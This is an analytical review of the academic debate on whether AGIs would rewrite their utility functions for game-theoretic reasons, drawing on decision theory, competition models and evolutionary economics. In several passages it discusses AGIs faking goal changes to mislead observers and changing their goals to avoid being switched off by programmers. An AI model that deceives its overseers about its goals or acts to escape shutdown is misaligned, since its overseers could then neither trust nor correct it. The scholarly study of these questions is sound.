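The first referee of *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* thought that updateless decision theory might undermine the whole argument. An agent that uses this theory chooses the best overall policy in advance and follows it, instead of choosing the best option at each moment. Such an AGI would still reward Alice after she had played Nice, because a policy of rewarding her earns 6 and a policy of cheating earns 0. It could go on valuing only paperclips, without a penalty for breaking promises. The referee added that an AGI that understood this would probably adopt updateless decision theory rather than change its utility function. The authors replied that they had not included such considerations, and the published paper says only that the choice of decision theory probably matters for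 cases such as blackmail.

Functional decision theory, a close relative, has similar effects. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe an agent that considers what would happen if its decision procedure gave a certain answer, given that others may already have predicted that answer. Suppose one box contains $1,000, and another contains $1,000,000 only if a reliable predictor expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind. The agent can see into both boxes. A causal decision theorist considers only what its action will cause, so it would take everything it saw. The predictor expects this and leaves the large box empty. A functional decision theorist would leave the $1,000 even with the million in plain view, so it nearly always finds the million there. The AGI is in the same position after Alice has played Nice.

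Häggström conceded a similar point in a 2021 footnote. His ultimatum, in which a captor orders a paperclip maximizer to value ecosystems instead, seems not to work on an agent that uses functional decision theory. He noted that the theory is controversial and that one motivation for it is to make agents immune to this kind of blackmail.

The scenarios differ in how much of them survives the objection, depending on what the other side responds to.

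| Scenario | What the other side responds to | Would an updateless AGI need a new goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Promises and threats to Alice | What the AGI will do after she moves | No |
| The castle | When the AGI would stay silent | No |
| Splitting $100 | Which offers it would reject | No |
| Blackmail | Whether it would pay | No |
| Surrogate goals | Which threats would influence it | No |
| Green paperclips | What it actually hates | Yes |
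| A captor who demands a new goal | The goal in its code | Only if a policy of refusing would not deter the captor |
| Programmers who fear its goal | The goal in its code | Yes, unless they can predict and trust its behaviour |

The last two rows differ in why the AGI is threatened. The captor issues an ultimatum because it expects the AGI to obey, so it may have no reason to issue one if it knows the AGI's policy is to refuse. Programmers who switch off paperclip maximizers for their own safety would do so whether or not they expected the AGI to give in, so refusing to change would only get it switched off. The AGI might be able to keep its goal if the programmers could see that its policy was to look after them permanently, even once it no longer needed them. But if they can read its goal and cannot verify its policy, it has to change the goal to avoid being switched off.

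The objection therefore shows that an AGI needs no new goal in most of the bargaining examples, provided it uses such a theory and can prove this to others. Alice will not play Nice just because the AGI is updateless. A penalty in its utility function for breaking promises may be easier to write and easier for her to check. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has a general method for working out, from observation and experiment, which other facts depend on an agent's decision procedure. They call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Until somebody solves it, changing the utility function may be the more practical way to make a commitment.

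### How would the others know?

Miller and his co-authors suggest several ways in which other agents could learn an AGI's utility function. The AGI could rewrite its code to be easier to understand and then show it to them. AGIs that wanted to keep the rest of their code private could all submit to a program that reveals only their utility functions. Even an AGI that showed nobody its code would reveal something about its utility function through its actions, as people reveal their preferences by what they buy. It could act against its own interests to mislead observers, but it would then achieve less of what it wants. Miller and his co-authors also suggest that an AGI might treat life on Earth well partly because of what powerful agents it expects to meet later would learn from this.

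Present-day AI systems are hard to read in this way. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, observe that a neural network's behaviour is stored in numbers that other agents can't interpret. They had language models write their strategies as source code instead, which language models can read fairly well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88% of the time, and 84% after the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings.

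These were short programs, whereas an AGI's goals might be spread across an enormous system. The code also described a strategy, not the goals of the model that wrote it. In another of Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments, models wrote new programs after every round, and each could see only the program its opponent had used in the previous round. This resembles, on a small scale, the second referee's worry that a reading of an AGI's utility function may be out of date by the time the AGI acts.

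Misreadings can also lead to large losses. In Glass's tournament, a strategy lost about five times as much when another player misread it and refused to share as when it misread another player and shared. An AGI in such an environment would have good reason to make its goals easy to read as well as acceptable.

The 2020 paper's condition that a utility function be "at least partially observable" is too weak, because other agents must also be able to detect the changes that would make the AGI treat them worse. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) studied programs that receive only partial information about each other. They proved that if each player can always switch to a program that acts differently but looks the same to its opponent, the stable outcomes in which neither player randomizes between programs are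 the same as if the programs could not see each other. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, this means both players defect. In their experiments, greater transparency made more cooperation possible.

An AGI has a strong reason to make such changes hard to detect. Under its original utility function, the best outcome is usually that others believe it has changed when it hasn't, or that the change undoes itself after serving its purpose. Miller and his co-authors expect other agents to realise this and look for evidence that is hard to fake. They also expect an AGI that has really changed to spend resources to make sure it doesn't revert, which reduces what it gains from changing.

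The arrangement can work even if Alice has some doubt. Suppose playing Nice lowers her payoff by 3 and the reward raises it by 5. She will play Nice if she thinks the chance of getting the reward is above 60%, so a changed AGI gets its full 6 even if she is only 70% sure it has changed. An unchanged AGI that made her equally sure would get 10. If enough AGIs tried this, her confidence would fall below 60%, and she would play Mean even to those that had changed.

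## Competition, convergence and the orthogonality thesis

Miller and colleagues expect AGIs to change their goals most where they have many rivals. They define a hyper-competitive environment by four features:

- Many AGIs compete for limited resources that they need to survive.
- An AGI that is slightly less competitive than its neighbours dies.
- The same technology is available to all the AGIs.
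- They do not work together to limit the competition.

The third feature matters because an AGI with better technology than its rivals could use some of its resources to make paperclips without falling behind. If there is a limit to what science can discover, all the competitors might eventually reach it and lose any technological advantage.

### Giving up a goal to stay alive

One of the three authors uses this example on the first day of a game theory course. A city close to famine asks Lord Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, for help. He destroys the remaining food and offers to free 70% of the residents from ever needing to eat again, choosing those who have mutilated themselves the most by the next day.

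Suppose each resident values being alive and unharmed at 100 and death at 0, and everyone plans to harm themselves enough to lose 20. Each resident then has a 70% chance of surviving with 80, an average value of 56. A resident who loses 21 instead is sure to survive with 79, so everyone has a reason to harm themselves slightly more than the others do. This stops only when the survivors are barely better off than the dead. The same number of people survive however much they harm themselves, so a binding agreement to limit the harm would cause no extra deaths.

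In the paper's model, AGIs sacrifice their goals in much the same way. Every day, each AGI meets another at random and plays a game in which both gain by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. They can reliably agree to cooperate only if each one's utility function shows that it means to cooperate with a partner whose utility function shows the same. Let p be the share of the utility function's weight that an AGI gives to influencing other agents, with 1 − p left for everything else it cares about. In the model, an AGI's resources rise with p. Suppose all the AGIs start at p = 0.5 and have barely enough resources to survive. One that moves to 0.51 gets slightly more, and those that don't follow it die. The survivors face the same choice at 0.51, and so on until p is close to 1. A paperclip maximizer accepts this because it may still make some paperclips if it gives them 1% of the weight,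 but it can't make any if it dies.

Miller and colleagues compare this to perfect competition, in which firms compete away their gains until they are no better off than they would be in their next best line of business, a condition economists call zero profit. The AGIs similarly compete away whatever they would otherwise have devoted to their original goals.

The assumption that resources keep rising with p needs more support than it gets. The paper's reason is that you would rather have an ally who puts 51% of the weight on not betraying friends than one who puts 50%. But a promise is credible once the penalty for breaking it exceeds the temptation. If an AGI would gain 4 units of utility by breaking a promise, a penalty of 500 is no more reassuring than a penalty of 5. So p might stop rising well short of 1 if the temptations were known and limited, but it would keep rising if partners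 always feared a bigger temptation later.

Miller and colleagues think the weight on paperclips would probably never fall to zero, because a former paperclip maximizer would have made itself unwilling to accept any change that reduced the expected number of paperclips. But if the slightest disadvantage is fatal, an AGI that keeps 1% of the weight on paperclips will die once a rival gives no weight to its own original goal. The AGI can keep that 1% and survive only if all its rivals have a similar disadvantage, or if the competition is a little less fierce than the definition requires.

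The fourth feature, the lack of coordination, may be the hardest to justify. The AGIs would all be better off if they agreed to cap p at, say, 0.5, and each could add a large penalty for exceeding the cap to its own utility function. Miller and colleagues recognise that rewriting utility functions lets AGIs trust each other as well as betray each other, and they are unsure whether AGIs would escape the race. Observability would help enforce a cap, but an AGI might still exceed it in a way that only one neighbour could see. Two AGIs can also check each other more easily than thousands can check everyone, so the AGIs could perhaps make deals in pairs and still fail to agree as a group.

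### Would they all end up with the same goal?

AGIs could abandon nearly all of their original goals and still differ from one another. One might protect itself by becoming vengeful, and another by becoming a generous ally. Convergence also requires that a single utility function be best for acquiring resources, so that any AGI without it would die. The journal version stresses that this is only a possibility, a warning missing from the preprint by Miller and colleagues.

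Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström give two reasons to doubt that competition would make AGIs converge on one utility function. First, the best utility function near a black hole may not be the best one in the empty space between galaxies. A single "meta" utility function could cover both places, though an AGI might store only the part it needed locally. Second, the best function may depend on which functions neighbouring AGIs have. If aggressive AGIs prevail over passive ones but waste resources fighting each other, the population will settle into a mix of the two, as it does with hard and flexible bargainers splitting $100.

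The first referee of *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* thought the paper gave little reason to expect convergence. In the referee's view, AGIs that modify themselves for strategic reasons could become more diverse or keep changing forever. They could also become less rational if they added so many special cases to their behaviour that it stopped being coherent. The referee suggested stating an assumption that would imply convergence, for example that strategic changes generally bring utility functions closer together.

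The referee also noticed that the argument starts from AGIs that cannot cooperate and ends with AGIs that all want the same thing, which should make cooperation easy. They could then stop the race that had made them alike. The referee did not believe that the argument is self-defeating, but thought the paper's framing invited that conclusion.

In reply, the authors put more emphasis on non-convergence and distinguished two ways AGIs could share a utility function. If they all value something like the total number of paperclips, they can work together. If each values its own survival, their utility functions have the same form but they are still rivals, like two people who each want the last seat in a lifeboat. The authors accepted that any convergence that helped AGIs cooperate would undermine the fourth feature, and so make further convergence less likely.

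### What economists have proved about visible preferences

Economists have studied a closely related question with models in which people act on their preferences, but the preferences that spread are those that bring the highest material payoff. Alger and Weibull (2018) survey this work in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*. Some of the main theorems come from Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), who modeled a very large population whose members meet in random pairs to play a symmetric game.

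A stable population behaves as materially selfish people would if nobody can see anybody else's preferences. When everybody's preferences are visible, behaviour can be stable only if it is efficient, meaning that no other behaviour would give the players more if both adopted it. In one prisoner's dilemma, for example, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. Suppose a population of selfish defectors is joined by agents who like to cooperate with anyone who will cooperate with them, and these newcomers make up 1% of the total. They recognise and cooperate with each other, and defect against everybody else. They average 1.01 while the selfish agents average 1, so the newcomers spread.

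This supports the 2020 paper's condition that others must be able to observe an AGI's utility function. It also suggests that visible goals can help agents escape wasteful competition, at least in pairs. The theorems do not cover a contest like Voldemort's, in which a whole city competes for a fixed number of places. They show which behaviour can be stable, but many different utility functions could produce that behaviour. This fits the second referee's view that the AGIs would converge in policy but not necessarily in utility function.

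Even the policies may differ. In another of Alger and Weibull's examples, two aggressive agents get −1 each and two peaceful ones get 2 each. When an aggressive agent meets a peaceful one, the aggressive agent gets 4 and the peaceful one gets 0. Some agents always act aggressively. The rest care only about their payoff, so they back down when they see an aggressor. The population is stable when 10 out of every 13 agents are always aggressive. Both types then average about 0.15, although they would average 0.67 if everyone cared only about payoffs and 2 if everyone were peaceful. The proof covers only these two types and one that is always peaceful, but it gives a precise form to Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström's doubt about aggressive and passive AGIs.

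The most useful preferences also vary from game to game. In one family of games, a player who puts in effort x while its partner puts in y gets (b − x)x + cxy. When c is positive, each player's effort makes the other's more productive. Evolution then favours putting a weight of 1 − c/2 on one's own payoff and c/2 on the partner's, because the partner responds to extra effort by working harder. The weight on the partner's payoff is 0.25 when c is 0.5 and −0.25 when c is −0.5, so in the second case the successful agents are spiteful. An AGI that had to play both games would need a utility function that made it kind in one and spiteful in the other. Such a function is possible, but it is closer to the paper's "meta" function than to a simple shared goal.

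The evidence is better for the claim that agents gain by changing their goals at all. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, proved that in almost every game of a broad class, and for almost every way of distorting a player's true payoffs, some degree of distortion benefits the player if others can see it. A player already choosing its best action loses almost nothing by moving slightly away from it. If the distortion shifts its action by 1%, the direct loss is on the order of 0.01%, but the gain from the other player's response can be on the order of 1%. They also gave an example in which distortions survive even though others observe preferences imperfectly.

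Heifetz and colleagues point out that their result also means players generally gain by hiring delegates with different preferences to play for them. This is very similar to an AGI designing its future self, although evolution changes preferences over generations and an AGI would choose its own. The theorem guarantees only that some distortion of preferences helps, and a small one may be best, so it gives no reason to expect an AGI to abandon nearly everything it cared about.

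### Pooling goals

An AGI can also give up most of its concern for its original goal without much loss to that goal. When the allied paperclip and thumbtack maximizers both adopt the half-and-half function, each halves the weight on its original goal, but the total weight on paperclips across the two AGIs stays the same. If a thousand AGIs with different goals adopted an equal mix of them all, each would put only 0.1% of its weight on its original goal, but all thousand would now put that much weight on it.

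The first referee called this "conservation of preferences" but thought it unlikely to be literally true. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström added a short section on it and conceded that it counts somewhat against their conclusion. The effect on the original goals also depends heavily on why the AGIs change. If they average their goals, the total weight on paperclips falls little, but if they raise p to 0.99 to survive, 99% of the weight on all their original goals disappears.

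The total weight is also a poor measure when some AGIs are more powerful than others. If the paperclip maximizer controlled 90% of the resources, an equal split would reduce the share going to paperclips from 90% to about 50%, so the maximizer would presumably demand most of the weight in the joint utility function.

### Does the goal depend on intelligence?

Miller and colleagues conclude that an AGI's utility function will probably become a function of its intelligence. Their argument has four steps:

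1. An AGI that does not dominate its environment can gain by changing its goal.
2. The change it makes depends on how well it understands game theory.
3. A more intelligent AGI understands game theory better.
4. So its goal comes to depend on its intelligence.

The first step is sound if other agents respond to the AGI's goal itself. If they respond only to what they expect the AGI to do, an updateless AGI might get the same benefits without changing its goal.

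The next two steps are plausible, but more intelligence can also mean less change. In the journal version of the opening story, the paperclip maximizer considers faking the change but decides against it because the programmers would probably catch an AGI of its current intelligence. A more intelligent AGI might get away with it, and an even more intelligent one might be too powerful to need to pretend. Sometimes intelligence hardly matters. Häggström's captor states its offer explicitly, so any machine that can compare 10¹⁷ paperclips with none will accept.

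Even if all four steps are right, the strong orthogonality thesis may still hold, because the claim that goals and intelligence levels are "compatible" in any environment is ambiguous. If "compatible" means only that an agent with a given goal and level of intelligence can exist, the scenarios don't count against the thesis, because the paperclip maximizer is already intelligent and still wants only paperclips when it works out that it should change its goal. They count against it only if "compatible" means that the agent would keep its goal.

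On that second reading, the argument has force. Suppose every AGI above a certain intelligence gives half the weight to the humans who could switch it off. This rules out the large class of goals that ignore those humans. But many different goals remain possible, because a former paperclip maximizer would still care about paperclips and a former stamp maximizer about stamps. An AGI's goal would depend on both its intelligence and its original goal.

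Hyper-competition would rule out far more goals, and on this reading one possible environment of this kind is enough to refute the strong thesis. But intelligence has little to do with why those goals are ruled out, because competition would eliminate an AGI that was too stupid to see why it should change as well as one that understood and refused.

The second referee was not persuaded that an AGI's utility function, and not just its policy, depends on its intelligence. Nobody would dispute that a smarter AGI acts differently. The p model avoids this objection by assuming that AGIs can reliably agree to cooperate only by showing each other their utility functions. If they could show each other their policies instead, they might all behave alike while still valuing different things.

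It is hard to find anyone who defends the strong thesis. Bostrom claimed only that intelligence and goals "could in principle" go together in almost any combination, and he had listed social reasons for changing a final goal. The closest thing to a defence is an idea that Häggström credits to the researcher Stuart Armstrong, in which an AI's goal moves through the space of possible goals as the AI revises it. The orthogonality thesis suggests that the goal could settle almost anywhere. If there were one true morality that every superintelligence had to follow, the goal could settle in only one place. There might also be a limited number of resting points, in which case people would have to give an AI a starting goal that leads to a good one. This version of orthogonality is about stability, but it does not require every goal to be stable in every environment.

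### Why the danger remains

The first referee believed that the paper's examples carried little or no weight against the usual arguments about AI risk, but worried that people would cite them as if they did. If AGIs bargain over a shared utility function, the result will include something for each major party, so it matters what kind of AGI represents humanity. Suppose ten equally powerful AGIs merge their goals. A tenth of the resources goes to human welfare if that is what our AGI cares about, but if ours is a paperclip maximizer, that tenth goes to paperclips and humanity has no representative in the bargain. The same reasoning applies to several AGIs competing on Earth, since each is a party to the bargain.

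In response to this worry, the authors added a new last sentence to the abstract, as the referee suggested. The referee proposed "weak orthogonality thesis" for the title, but the authors chose "strong", which is the thesis they dispute. The referee also thought the story made a happy outcome look too easy, and asked why the AGI couldn't simply mislead the humans. Only the journal version includes the passage in which the AGI considers pretending.

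The story offers some hope, since the paperclip maximizer comes to care about humanity, but it does so while people can still switch it off. An AGI that became dominant before anyone could threaten it would have no such reason to change. If anything, the hyper-competitive scenario adds a risk, because even a well-designed AGI that began by caring only about human welfare would have to give up almost all of that concern to survive among thousands of ruthless peers.

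### The exchange with Müller and Cannon

The standard argument that AI threatens human survival has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argued that the two premises use "intelligence" in different senses. On their account, an AI would need general intelligence to escape human control, and general intelligence includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. The orthogonality thesis, however, is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. They imagined a superintelligent Go program that works out that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning, and asked why it couldn't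 also work out that killing all humans is bad.

Häggström replied that a machine that cares only about winning at Go could consider the idea but would reject it, because for such a machine an outcome is bad only if it means fewer wins. He then used his ultimatum scenario to challenge the distinction itself. The kidnapped paperclip maximizer reflects on its final goal and replaces it in order to get more paperclips, so an AI can revise its goals using only instrumental intelligence. The new goal need not be ethical, since a captor that wanted thumbtacks would have produced a thumbtack maximizer. Häggström also cited the 2020 paper for other cases in which machines rewrite their goals for game-theoretic reasons.

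He conceded that most of this reasoning would fail if there were moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and feel compelled to act on. He doubted that such truths exist, but thought the possibility should lower our estimate of the risk somewhat.

Müller and Cannon had also cited the 2020 paper, as one of several works that might point to a "middle way" between an AI that never questions its final goals and one that questions them without limit. They did not pursue the idea, so their citation is at most a mild case of what the referee had feared.

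In this exchange Häggström treated changes of goal as rare exceptions, whereas Miller and colleagues had concluded in 2020 that they were likely for any AGI not powerful enough to ignore what others want. The two positions are closer than they look, because Häggström was defending an argument about an AI that has escaped human control. If that AI also has no powerful rivals, Miller and colleagues too expected it to keep its goal. If several AGIs of similar power emerged together, the 2020 conclusion that goal changes are likely would apply.
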